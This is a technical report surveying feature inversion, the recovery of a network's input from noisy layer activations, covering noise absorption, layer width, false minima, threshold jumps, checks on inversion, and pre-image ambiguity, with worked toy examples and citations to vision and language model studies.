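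An earlier bound, from *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023), adds up the eigenvalues of the matrix before inverting, so weak directions barely affect it. For two input directions with singular values 1 and 0.01, noise of σ = 0.1 and no prior knowledge, the earlier bound is about 0.02, while Hwang and colleagues' is about 50, nearly all of it from the weak direction. If the inputs are known to have a standard deviation of 0.2 around a known mean, the newer bound falls to 0.024. The error in the weak direction is then almost exactly the 0.2 expected from guessing the mean, so the activation adds almost no information about that direction.

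Hwang and colleagues tested the bound on several kinds of network. For Gaussian inputs and linear maps, the best possible estimator reached it. On images, gradient descent with a learned image prior did better than a trained decoder when the layer had more units than the input had numbers, but worse when the layer had fewer. Errors in deep, trained layers were often well above the bound. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the bound may miss some of the difficulty that depth adds, or that their attacks may have been too weak at those depths.

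Stopping the descent early limits the amplification of noise, because the search fits strong directions first. For a linear map and step size η, the noise-induced shift along a direction of strength s reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ of its final size after t steps. With η = 1 and s = 0.01, that fraction is less than a tenth after 1,000 steps, so an error that would eventually reach 10 is still below 1. But the search has also removed less than a tenth of the initial error along that direction, so the estimate there is still mostly the starting value and is safe to use only if that value was a reasonable guess.

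### The noise that no input reproduces

Least squares splits the noise into two perpendicular parts:

n = JJ⁺n + (I − JJ⁺)n

Some change of input reproduces the first part, JJ⁺n, so the search moves the input and f(x̂) contains that noise. No small change of input reproduces the second part, which remains in the residual. If the layer has D units, the expected squared lengths of the two parts are

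- reproducible noise: σ² · rank(J)
- irreproducible noise: σ² · (D − rank(J))

because independent noise of equal variance has the same expected energy in every direction, and the changes of activation that an input can produce span rank(J) directions.

In the three-unit network, the input shift (0.4, −0.2) changes the activation by (0.4, −0.2, 0.2), which has a squared length of 0.24. The remaining noise, (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1), has a squared length of 0.03, and the two add up to 0.27, the squared length of the whole noise vector. With rank 2 and three units, the search would absorb two thirds of the noise on average, or 0.18 out of 0.27. It absorbed more here because this noise happened to resemble a change of input more than usual.

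Dividing the squared length of the residual by D therefore underestimates σ². The correct divisor is D − rank(J). For one noisy response of a three-unit layer with a Jacobian of rank 2, the divisor is 1, so the estimate is very unreliable. For a layer with 400,000 units and a Jacobian of rank 150,000, the standard error would be about 0.3 per cent of σ², if the linear approximation holds and the noise is independent and equally strong in all units.

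The shift in the recovered input also depends on where the noise enters. If it enters at the input, as a small disturbance ε of the pixels, the activation changes by Jε, and inversion returns x + ε with no residual and no amplification, however small the singular values of J are. Noise in an intermediate layer may have an effect anywhere between this case and that of independent noise at the matched layer.

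### Wide and narrow layers

The rank of J is at most the number of units in the layer or the number of numbers in the input, whichever is smaller. If the layer has ten times as many units as the input has numbers, changing the input can reproduce at most a tenth of the noise on average, and the search discards the rest. This limit does not apply when the layer has fewer units than the input has numbers.

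The three-unit network can also illustrate a narrow layer. Suppose an experimenter records only the third unit, which computes the sum of the inputs, and reads 3.3 instead of the true 3. A search starting from (1, 1) moves both inputs equally and stops at (1.65, 1.65). The residual is zero even though the recovered sum contains all of the noise, so a zero residual is no evidence that the response was free of noise. The search also leaves the difference between the two inputs at its starting value of 0, while the true difference is 1.

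The effective width of a layer of rectified units is its number of active units. A silent unit contributes only zeros to J, so noise added after its rectifier goes into the residual as long as the unit stays silent. Behrmann and colleagues gave a digit classifier with 784 input pixels a first layer of 3,500 units because about 784 of them were then likely to be active. Some test images activated more than 784 units and some fewer. So a layer with over four times as many units as inputs can have barely enough active units to determine the input.

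Redundancy works best when many units measure the same quantity. *Noise and Neuronal Heterogeneity* (Barber and Ristig, 2010) analyses N model neurons that receive the same stimulus. Each neuron adds its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Barber and Ristig estimated the stimulus from the number of neurons that fired. When the stimulus is near the threshold, the variance of this estimate is πσ²/(2N), so with 100 neurons its standard deviation is about σ/8.

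Their model is also an exception to the practice of switching off the noise during the search. Without noise, neurons with the same threshold all fire or all stay silent, so the derivative of the response is zero almost everywhere. Noise makes the proportion that fires rise smoothly with the stimulus, so gradient descent would need to use this proportion, the average response, as its forward map.

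Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can discard noise in a deep nonlinear network too. To clean up a noisy image y, they minimised ½‖G(x) − y‖², where G is a network that generates n pixels from k numbers and k is smaller than n. This is the same problem as inversion with G as the forward map. The cleaned image retained about k/n of the noise energy, apart from factors that depend on the network's depth and, logarithmically, on its width. This agrees with the share rank(J)/D from the linear analysis.

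The theorem assumes rectified layers with random Gaussian weights, with each layer much wider than the one before. The required widths grow with roughly the 180th power of the number of layers, far beyond any real network. Because the loss is nearly flat around a negative multiple of the true input, the algorithm compares x with −x before each step and continues from the one with the lower loss. Heckel and colleagues found in experiments that the method works under much weaker conditions, including with networks trained on real images.

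### How much noise trained networks tolerate

Onoo and colleagues measured this tolerance in large trained networks, using 64 photographs from ImageNet and 64 web texts of at most 256 tokens each. The vision networks were VGG19, several sizes of the transformers CLIP and DINOv2, and the autoencoder SDXL-VAE. The language models were BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT. At selected layers, including all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19, they added Gaussian noise to the activations at ten strengths, then searched for an input whose activations matched the noisy ones.

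They chose noise strengths that gave correlation distances from 0.1 to 0.99. By their formula for the noise variance, a distance of 0.7 corresponds to noise with about ten times the activation's variance. For images, they adjusted the weights of an untrained image-generating network, known as a deep image prior, instead of the pixels.

Onoo and colleagues define an input's representation size at a given layer as the largest distance between the clean and noisy activations at which the search still recovers that input. They counted an image as recovered if its correlation distance from the original was below 0.1 in pixel space, and a text if fewer than 30 per cent of its tokens were wrong.

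The early layers of VGG19 tolerated a lot of noise. The table shows the average representation sizes and their standard deviations across images. The last three columns were calculated for this report, using images of 224 by 224 pixels, and are not results from Onoo and colleagues. They give the noise variance corresponding to each average size, the number of units, and the largest share of the noise that a small change in the input could reproduce on average.

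| Space | Representation size | Noise variance ÷ activation variance | Units | Largest reproducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 27 | 3,211,264 | 4.7% |
| conv2_1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 20 | 1,605,632 | 9.4% |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 13 | 802,816 | 18.8% |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 ± 0.30 | 1.8 | 401,408 | 37.5% |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.3 | 100,352 | No limit |
| Pixels only | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 1.2 | 150,528 | No limit |

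Each share is the number of input values, 150,528, divided by the number of units in the layer. The layer conv5_1 has fewer units than the input has values, so its width doesn't limit the share.

Representation size falls as the layers get narrower, as the linear analysis predicts, but width cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying the noise variance by the largest reproducible share gives an upper estimate of how much noise the recovered input has absorbed. This estimate is about 1.3 to 2.4 times the activation's variance in the first three layers, 0.7 times in conv4_1 and at most 0.3 times in conv5_1. The deeper layers therefore seem to tolerate less absorbed noise, which would be expected if their weak directions were weaker, as in Behrmann and colleagues' smaller network. The comparison is rough because noise this strong is far outside the range of a linear approximation, and because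 silent units and the image prior would both lower the reproducible share.

The "pixels only" row shows how much the prior contributes. Onoo and colleagues removed VGG19, added noise directly to the images and fitted the deep image prior to the noisy images. A search over the pixels themselves would have returned the noisy image, giving a size of about 0.1, the threshold for recovery. The prior raised it to 0.32. The sizes for the first three layers in the table are well above 0.32, so the prior alone cannot explain them. The average for conv4_1 is only slightly above 0.32, with large differences between images, and conv5_1 is below it. Onoo and colleagues also inverted the VGG19 layers by adjusting pixels directly and report that their findings hold without the prior.

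The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP behaved like those of VGG19. However, searches with the deep image prior were unstable on CLIP and often produced an image of a single colour. Such a failure is weak evidence of how much information the layer contains. Across the vision models, layers with more units tended to have larger representation sizes, though this tendency was weaker in deeper layers.

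### Results that redundancy does not explain

Among the language models, the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m allowed nearly perfect recovery at distances up to 0.7. GPT-2 did not allow accurate recovery from noisy activations, although its results were well above chance at most noise levels. GPT-2 Large and OPT-1.3b were among the weaker models. Onoo and colleagues found no clear relationship between representation size and either a language model's layer width or its vocabulary size, and they consider the differences between models unexplained.

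For text, the number of units is a poor guide to how noise affects the recovered input. The search relaxes each token to a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in BERT, and finally picks the entry with the largest weight. This relaxed input has far more numbers than the layer has units per token, so the linear analysis would predict that the search could reproduce all of the noise. But noise can shift the weights considerably without changing the token picked, so choosing whole tokens removes much of it.

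One of the BERT examples also shows errors that did not come from the noise. At the deepest of the four layers tested, the search got 15 per cent of the tokens wrong with no noise, but 6 per cent wrong at a distance of 0.2. Since noise is unlikely to have made the activation more informative, the optimisation probably reached a worse solution on the clean target. Error rates at this depth therefore reflect both noise and an imperfect search.

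Onoo and colleagues also found that, in VGG19, eight correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes than eight misclassified ones, especially in later layers. They suggest that representation size could help diagnose individual predictions. With so few images, the difference could have other causes. For example, a picture of a single object on a plain background may be easier both to classify and to reconstruct.

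Four images of random pixels had a representation size of zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the measure reflects the nature of an image and how well the network has learned to handle it. The deep image prior offers a simpler explanation. According to *Unlearned Neural Networks as Image Priors*, a set of lecture notes from Northeastern University, such a prior strongly resists noise and fits the clean part of an image first. A search that resists producing random pixels may fail to recover a random image even from its clean activation. The zero in VGG19's first layer makes this likely, because that layer has more than 20 times as many units as the input has numbers, whatever the image. Repeating the runs without the prior on random images would show which explanation is right, since those runs used the 64 photographs.

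### A region of activations, or error correction

To explain the large sizes, Onoo and colleagues built a model of 100 neurons that respond to a single number between 0 and 1. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred value, and these values are evenly spaced. They added noise to the 100 responses and looked for the input whose noise-free responses were closest. Many widely scattered responses gave the same input. The linear analysis predicts this for small noise, because a one-number input can reproduce on average only 1 per cent of the noise in 100 neurons.

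Onoo and colleagues define what an activation represents as whatever a readout procedure, here feature inversion, recovers from it, regardless of what caused the activation. An input then corresponds to a region of activations instead of the single point f(x). They argue that this definition suits cases such as illusions and dreams, in which the content of brain activity does not match what the eyes receive. Under this definition, a noisy activation h represents its deterministic counterpart x̂. If x̂ differs from the true input x, then h misrepresents x.

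A simpler interpretation is that the network's code is redundant, so errors in it can be corrected. On this view, f(x) is the code for x, h is a damaged copy of that code, and x̂ is an estimate of x. If someone sends every letter three times and "aab" arrives, the receiver can infer that the letter was probably "a" without treating "aab" as another way of writing "a".

The recovery results fit both readings, because any forward map with more active units than inputs has regions of activations that all lead back to the same input. In the three-unit network, the activations (1, 2, 3) and (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) both lead back to the input (1, 2), since the difference between them is perpendicular to every change in the activation that a change in the input can produce. Random weights would also give such regions. The regions result from the network's width and the rule of choosing the closest activation,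 so training doesn't have to create them. Training can still affect their size, through the singular values and curvature of f.

The size of the region also depends on the readout. Changing the image prior or the number of steps can change which activations lead back to an input, even if the network stays the same. Onoo and colleagues allow for this, since their definition works with any readout. A representation size therefore describes a network together with a search procedure, so comparisons between networks are fair only if the search works equally well on each.

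Whether the region matters to the network itself is a separate question. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) distinguishes between information that an outside decoder could extract and information that the trained network uses for its task. A classifier may retain enough detail to reconstruct an image even though its later layers have no access to that detail. *Representation with a capital 'R'* similarly distinguishes between encoding something and using it within a system. Feature inversion is a powerful outside decoder because it can run the forward map thousands of times to invert a single activation.

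Passing the noisy activations through the rest of the network would test the stronger reading. If the later layers respond to h much as they respond to f(x), the network itself treats the two activations as equivalent. If they respond differently even though inversion recovers x from both, the search is correcting the error. Ren and colleagues changed a classifier's label for some images by adding noise to a hidden layer, so the second outcome is possible. Nobody has yet compared how much noise inversion and the later layers tolerate for the same layers and images, and the linear analysis gives no reason to expect the two amounts to agree. Inversion discards noise that no change of input can produce, whereas the next layer applies its fixed weights to all of it.

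## Telling a failed search from an activation no input can produce

If f(x̂) still differs from h when a search ends, the remaining error has four possible causes. Noise may have moved h outside the reachable set, so that every input leaves some error. The search may have stopped at a local minimum or on a plateau, a flat region where the gradient is zero. It may have run for too few steps. Or a prior may be keeping the input away from the best fit. Only the error due to noise is a property of the activation, and a better search would remove the rest.

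### What the end point reveals

The three-unit network with noisy response (1.3, 1.7, 3.3) can end in most of these ways, depending on how the experimenter runs the search.

| Outcome | Input | Loss | Gradient of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | (1.4, 1.8) | 0.015 | (0, 0) |
| Stopped after three steps | (1.468, 1.731) | 0.0197 | (0.067, −0.070) |
| Held back by a prior | (1.1, 1.3) | 0.505 | (−1.1, −1.3) |
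| Plateau, all units silent | (−1, −1) | 7.735 | (0, 0) |
| Plateau, two units silent | (−3, 1.7) | 6.29 | (0, 0) |

If the search had too few steps, the gradient is not yet zero and the loss is still falling. But a small gradient is weak evidence that the search has finished, because the gradient along an input direction with singular value s is s² times the remaining distance to the solution. With s = 0.01 and a gradient of 0.001, the input is still 10 units from the solution, even though the loss has only 0.005 left to fall. A safer test is to double the number of steps and check whether x̂ moves.

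The prior in the table adds ½‖x‖² to the error, which favours small inputs. The total gradient at (1.1, 1.3) is zero because the prior's gradient cancels the error's. The test is to remove the prior and continue the search from there, which lowers the loss from 0.505 to 0.015. Priors can have a large effect in real networks too. When Feather and colleagues used their strongest smoothness prior at the first rectified layer of the image classifier AlexNet, only 2 of 400 searches matched the target well enough to pass their criteria. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that a strong prior made the fit much worse at early layers but had little or no effect at deep ones.

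A plateau is harder to recognise because the gradient is zero there, as it is at the best fit. Every unit is silent at (−1, −1), but a search can also get stuck with some units active. For example, a search starting at (−3, 1) activates only the second unit, raises the second input number to 1.7 and stops. Small changes to the first number then have no effect because the two units that depend on it are silent.

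A flat direction alone is weak evidence of a failed search, since many layers' outputs stay the same under some changes of input even at the best fit. The clearer sign is a unit that is inactive in f(x̂) but much more active in h than noise could explain. At (−3, 1.7), the first and third units are inactive, while their targets are 1.3 and 3.3. Restarting from a different input usually solves the problem. In this network, any start with at least one sufficiently positive number works.

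### A network with false minima

A local minimum has a zero gradient and no flat direction, so nothing at the end point distinguishes it from the best fit except its loss. Adding two units to the circle example creates such minima. Let

f(x) = (cos x, sin x, cos 3x, sin 3x)

and let the target be f(0) = (1, 0, 1, 0), without noise. The loss is

L(x) = 2 − cos x − cos 3x

The derivative of the loss, sin x + 3 sin 3x, is zero at 0, ±1.15, ±1.99 and π. The loss is zero at x = 0, rises to 2.54 at ±1.15, falls to 1.46 at ±1.99 and rises to 4 at π. The points ±1.99 are therefore false minima. They occur because 3x is almost a full turn there, so the second pair of units nearly matches the target while the first pair does not.

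With small steps, descent reaches the true input only from a start within 1.15 of it, a range that covers about 37 per cent of the circle. A single random start therefore fails 63 per cent of the time, but ten independent starts all fail only about 1 per cent of the time. The experimenter keeps the result with the lowest loss.

Restarts become less effective as the share of good starts shrinks. If only 1 per cent of starts lead to the best fit, ten restarts fail 90 per cent of the time, and it takes 459 to reduce the chance of failure to 1 per cent. The share can easily be this small when the input has many numbers. If it has ten, each encoded by its own four units as above, the loss has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minima, and a random start reaches the lowest about four times in 100,000.

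Better starting points can replace some restarts. In the four-unit network, the search can first match only cos x and sin x, which create no false minimum, and then match all four units. For a clean target, this works from every start except exactly π. *Optimizing Intermediate Representations of Generative Models for Phase Retrieval* (2022) reports that a different choice of starting points also reduced the need for restarts in phase retrieval, the recovery of an image from measurements that lack phase information.

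Methods that use curvature have the same weakness. Pattichis and colleagues note that their root-finding method is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to a solution. They therefore run each result through the network and return an error if it does not produce the prescribed output. For a noisy response, this check would need a tolerance, because even a perfect search may not match the response exactly.

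### When noise makes the wrong input fit best

Noise can turn a false minimum into the lowest one. The activations f(0) and f(1.99) are 1.71 apart. Suppose the true input is 0 and noise moves h from f(0) straight towards f(1.99). Both minima stay where they were, and only their losses change. When the noise has covered 40 per cent of the distance, the loss is 0.23 at x = 0 and 0.52 at x = 1.99. At 60 per cent, the two losses have swapped. The best-fitting input has jumped from 0 to 1.99, skipping the values in between because their activations are further from h.

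Noise in other directions usually makes the estimate drift. The Jacobian at x = 0 has length √10, so for small noise the drift has a standard deviation of σ/√10. The estimate jumps to a rival minimum only if the noise component towards that minimum exceeds 0.85, half the distance to it. The chance is about 0.2 per cent per rival at σ = 0.3 and 8 per cent at σ = 0.6.

| Noise σ | Typical drift | Chance of a jump, per rival | Share of mean squared input error due to jumps |
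|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.001% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.2% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 8% | 94% |

These figures assume that the competing minima don't move, so they are rough at σ = 0.6, where the minima shift noticeably. They still show a threshold between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3. Over that range, the typical drift grows by half, while jumps go from contributing a negligible share of the mean squared error to causing most of it, though they remain rare.

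Communications engineers have long known this threshold effect. Merhav (2010), in *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics*, describes it for a receiver that estimates a number, such as the arrival time of a pulse, from a noisy signal. As the number varies, the noise-free signal traces a curve. A longer curve reduces small errors because the same change in the number moves the signal further. But if the signal's energy is limited, a long curve has to fold, which brings the signals for very different numbers close together. Noise that pushes the signal towards a neighbouring fold can then cause a large error in the estimate.

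The four-unit network has the same tradeoff. Its curve is 19.9 long, compared with 6.3 for the circle, and its drift is smaller by a factor of √10, but it has two rivals and the circle has none. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) finds this tradeoff in groups of neurons, each of which responds to a preferred range of stimuli. Narrower ranges lengthen the curve of average responses and reduce local errors, but if the curve becomes too long for the available space, jumps between its folds become more likely. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* calls these jumps catastrophic errors and traces the distinction between them and local errors back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

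Merhav also points out that a high-dimensional signal can have many rivals in different directions, and noise needs to be large towards only one of them. If the four-unit network had 100 independent rivals at the same distance, the chance that at least one would beat the true minimum at σ = 0.3 would be about 20 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. Nobody has counted the rivals in large vision or language networks, so the noise level at which their inversions begin to jump has to be measured experimentally.

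Restarts cannot correct a jump, because they help the search find the lowest minimum, and after a jump the lowest minimum is the wrong one. Merhav describes the threshold as a fundamental limit, not a fault of the estimation method. The experimenter has to reduce the noise or add information. Averaging four repeats would halve σ from 0.6 to 0.3 and cut the chance of a jump to each rival from 8 to 0.2 per cent. Knowing in advance that x lies between −1 and 1 would rule out both rivals.

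### Networks without false minima

Finding the best input for an arbitrary network is computationally intractable in the worst case, but gradient descent provably succeeds for some random networks. Hand and Voroninski (2017) studied networks with rectified units, independent Gaussian weights and no biases (the constants that units normally add to their weighted sums) in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*. Each layer must be larger than the one before by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the earlier layer's size. If the target is noise-free, then with high probability some small step lowers the squared error from every input outside two small regions, one around the true input x and the other around a negative multiple of x. The zero input is a local maximum, so the search moves away from it.

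A wide random layer doesn't have the plateaus of the three-unit network, because any nonzero input activates about half of its units and so never leaves them all inactive. How many units two inputs both activate depends almost entirely on the angle between the inputs, which gives the loss a simple shape.

The region opposite x arises because x and −x activate complementary sets of units in the first layer, so their activations there are at right angles. A second random layer reduces the angle to about 71 degrees, and a third to about 60. As depth increases, f(−x) becomes more like f(x), so an input opposite to x can match part of the target. After two layers, the best-fitting input opposite to x is 0.32 times as long as x, and its length approaches that of x as the network gets deeper.

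In experiments by Heckel and colleagues, the search usually reached the best fit even without comparing each input with its negative, although they note that some networks have a local minimum opposite x. Their guarantee for noisy targets applies only when the noise is below a limit that falls with the 16th power of the number of layers, so it does not rule out jumps at higher noise. Within the range that such theorems cover, the error in the recovered input grows gradually. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) shows, in theory and in simulations, that it grows in proportion to the noise.

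Later work relaxed the requirement on width. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) removes the logarithm, so each layer needs to be larger than the one before it only by a constant factor. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) allows some layers to be smaller than the ones before them. Both papers still assume random weights. A survey, *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), lists random weights and expansion as the two main assumptions behind such guarantees.

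Trained networks violate these assumptions to different degrees. The theory was built for generators, which turn a short list of numbers into an image and so tend to expand. An image classifier such as VGG19 expands the image in its first layer, but its later layers shrink. It also has biases, and its trained weights repeat across image positions. Heckel and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption partly by noting that the weights of trained networks, including AlexNet, often have roughly Gaussian statistics. But weights with a Gaussian histogram need not be independent, and the proofs rely on how the weights within a layer are arranged.

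The experimental evidence on trained networks is mixed. Heckel and colleagues trained two small networks to generate handwritten digits from 10 or 20 numbers, then used them to clean up noisy digits. The average squared error rose roughly in proportion to the noise variance, as the theory predicts for random weights. Frequent jumps would have made it rise faster. But *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) presents a layer-by-layer algorithm for rectified generators with non-random weights. It did better than gradient descent in tests, so descent doesn't always find the best available input. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* describes a convergence proof for regularised inversion that does not need differentiable units, but the full problem with several layers remains open, so an experimenter working with a trained network has to test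 the search.

### Checking an inversion

The natural first test is to invert the clean activation of a known input x. Since x itself gives zero error, any leftover error comes from the search or the prior.

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, used this test to find out why their reconstructions were imperfect. They recovered images from a limited number of measurements by searching over the inputs of an image generator. An image that the generator cannot produce corresponds to an activation outside the reachable set. When they generated the test images from random inputs, the search recovered them almost perfectly from few measurements. They then gave the search complete real images, so that missing measurements could not cause error. The error per pixel was still 0.005 for handwritten digits and 0.020 for faces, compared with 0.009 and 0.028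 when the search had 100 measurements of each digit and 500 of each face. They concluded that most of the error came from images that the generator could not produce.

They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes the search works as well on unreachable targets as on reachable ones. Noise can change which minimum is lowest, so the experimenter should repeat the test after adding noise of the expected strength to f(x), then compare the loss at x̂ with the loss at x. If the loss at x̂ is higher, the search has failed, since x fits better. If the loss at x̂ is lower but x̂ is far from x, the result is a jump, in which noise has made a wrong input fit better. In the four-unit network, a search that stops at 1.99 on the clean target has a loss of 1.46, while the true input has a loss of 0. When noise moves the target 60 per cent of the way to the rival's activation, the loss is 0.23 at the rival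 and 0.52 at the true input.

Tests on clean activations also show how much error to expect even without noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the activations of real photographs in AlexNet and were left with errors of 10 to 20 per cent of the target's squared length, even with a weak prior. If the same search left a 15 per cent error on a noisy activation, that would not be evidence that no input could produce it. In most cases, with a suitable prior strength, the network gave over 80 per cent of the reconstructions the same label as the original photographs, so the leftover error usually made little difference to the classification.

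The true input behind the response of interest is usually unknown, but the experimenter can still compare the squared length of the residual with its expected value, σ²(n − rank J), where n is the number of units. In the four-unit network this is 3σ², or 0.27 at σ = 0.3. A search stuck at a false minimum would leave a squared residual of about 3.2 on average, which is easy to recognise. At σ = 0.6 the averages are 1.1 for a successful search and about 3.9 for a stuck one, and random variation makes the two cases overlap. This comparison can't detect a jump at any noise level, because the wrong input fits better than the true one.

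The experimenter should estimate σ from something other than the residual, for example from the differences between repeated responses to the same input. Otherwise, a failed search will look like strong noise. For text, a search over tokens may give a more direct sign by finding that none of them matches the activation.

Feather and colleagues judged success against chance. They measured the similarity between activations for a million random pairs of natural images or sounds. A generated input passed only if its match to the target was outside this range on three measures (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio) and the model gave it the same label as the original. This excludes very poor matches, but a match can be far better than chance and still leave much more error than the noise explains. For noisy responses, a comparison with residuals from known inputs with similar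 noise added would be more suitable.

The experimenter should also repeat the search from many starts and compare the losses and the inputs. If the losses differ, some searches have failed. Similar losses are less informative, because searches can fail equally badly. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 24 images from 24 random starts each. Except with the strongest prior, the leftover error, as a fraction of the target's squared length, varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. They took this as evidence that the reconstructions differed because of information the network discards, not because of poor local minima. In the four-unit network, however, the false minima at 1.99 and −1.99 have exactly the same loss, and the size of that loss shows that both are wrong.

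*Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* (2026) fits networks to signals such as medical scans and proposes adding restarts until the largest disagreement between solutions stops growing. The paper notes that this cannot prove success, since every run may have reached the same poor minimum.

Experimenters should report solutions with nearly equal losses together. Under Gaussian noise, if two inputs differ in loss by ΔL, the response is exp(ΔL/σ²) times as probable under the one with the lower loss. In the example where the wrong input has a loss of 0.23 and the true input 0.52, this ratio is only 2.2 at σ = 0.6. An experimenter who kept only the solution with the lowest loss would therefore discard the true input on weak evidence.

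None of these checks detects an inaccurate forward map. Goswami and Grover first suggested that local minima might explain why their numerical inversion of a learned model did badly. When they repeated the inversion of the cosine using the true function instead of the learned one, the error became small even with few training examples. The learned function had appeared to fit the test data well, but inversion magnified its small errors. They could detect this because they fed each estimated input back into the true system and compared the response with the target.

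## When many inputs fit: mapping the alternatives and choosing one

Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds two input numbers, and its activation is 3. The inputs (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−10, 13) all produce this activation, as does every other point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 3. The squared error is zero at all of these points, so it can't be used to choose among them.

Gradient descent still returns only one of the inputs that fit. As in the earlier example of a narrow layer, every step changes both input numbers equally, so their difference stays the same. A search from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), and a search from (2, 0) ends at (2.5, 0.5). Each returns the fitting input closest to its start. The starting point therefore acts as a hidden prior, and an experimenter who always starts from zero is in effect choosing the smallest input that fits.

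The optimiser can be a hidden prior too. If the unit computes x₁ + 2x₂ instead, plain gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.6, 1.2). Adam ends at (1, 1) because it divides each input number's step by the size of that number's gradient, which moves both numbers equally.

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) describes an extreme case in photo restoration. If some pixels are missing and the error is measured only on the others, gradient descent directly on the pixels leaves the missing ones at their starting values.

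### Why a perfect match can leave the input open

Small changes of input in a direction v leave the layer's activations essentially unchanged if Jv = 0, where J is the Jacobian. For the adding unit, J is (1, 1) and this direction is (1, −1). A layer with D units and n input numbers has at least n − D independent directions of this kind. For a layer of 1,000 units and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is at least 149,528. Behrmann and colleagues gave a digit classifier a first layer of only 100 units for 784 pixels. They could then alter a picture of a 3 until it looked like a 6 or a 4 without changing any of the 100 activations.

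Silent units cause ambiguity even in layers with enough units. An active rectified unit gives an equation for the input, but a silent one gives only the inequality that its weighted sum was not positive. In the three-unit network from the earlier examples, the input (1, −3) produces the activation (1, 0, 0). The first unit fixes x₁ at 1. The second and third units are silent, so x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The pre-image is therefore every input (1, x₂) with x₂ ≤ −1. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that the pre-image of a rectified layer's output can be empty, a single input or a whole region.

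Behrmann and colleagues showed how to distinguish these cases. If the weights of the active units span all input directions, the pre-image is a single input. Otherwise, a linear program can check whether the inequalities enclose a bounded region. In their digit classifier with 3,500 first-layer units, test images that activated at least 784 units, the number of pixels, had bounded pre-images, presumably single points. Between 723 and 784 active units, some pre-images were bounded and others were unbounded. Below that range, all were unbounded. Images within a bounded region differed imperceptibly because the equations already constrained them so tightly. Adding limits on pixel values to the inequalities would bound the other regions too.

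*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a rectified layer with fewer than twice as many units as input dimensions always maps some different inputs to the same activation. If the units have no biases, a unit that is active for an input u is inactive for −u, so at least one of the two inputs activates no more than half the units. That input activates fewer units than it has dimensions, so it can change slightly in some direction without changing the activation. Twice as many units as input dimensions can be enough if the weights come in opposite pairs. For example, if a layer outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), subtracting the second from the first gives x.

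A layer with independent random weights needs more units to be one-to-one. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proves a sharp threshold for large layers with Gaussian weights and no biases. Some inputs almost certainly share an activation when the layer has fewer units per input number than the threshold, and almost certainly none do when it has more. The threshold lies between 4 and 7, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7. The first convolutional layer of VGG19 has about 21 units per input number, but its weights are trained and repeat across the image, so the theorem doesn't settle whether that layer is one-to-one.

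A layer can also give some inputs the same output while keeping the ones that matter distinct. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of a layer that only rectifies its inputs, which is one-to-one on positive inputs but gives many negative ones the same output.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small neighbourhood and discards its position. If max(x₁, x₂) = 3, one number is 3 and the other can be anything up to 3. Only the larger number has a nonzero derivative, so a search from (2, 1) ends at (3, 1) and a search from (1, 2) ends at (1, 3). The starting point therefore determines where the bright pixel appears. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) note in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* that DeconvNet, another visualisation method, also uses the recorded locations of these maxima. Its pictures can therefore show positions that the pooled activation alone would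 not determine.

### Near-ties within the noise

Behrmann and colleagues distinguish input changes that leave the activation exactly the same from those that move it by at most a small amount ε. When the response is noisy, both kinds leave the input uncertain. Noise of standard deviation σ becomes an input error of σ/s along a direction with singular value s, so the usual 95 per cent range in that direction is ±1.96σ/s, which is infinite if s = 0.

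Averaging 100 independent responses to the same input would make a finite range ten times narrower, but it would not narrow the range along a direction with s = 0. Only another layer, a different measurement or a prior can resolve such an exact tie.

Changing the network's nonlinearity can turn exact ties between inputs into near-ties. A leaky rectifier multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. In the three-unit network with input (1, −3) and a slope of 0.01, the second unit would output −0.03 instead of 0. That output would determine the second input number if there were no noise, but noise of σ = 0.1 on each unit makes it almost useless, because an uncertainty of 0.1 in the output corresponds to an uncertainty of 10 in the unit's sum.

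For rectified layers that are one-to-one, Puthawala and colleagues prove that some constant C > 0 satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ C‖x − x′‖

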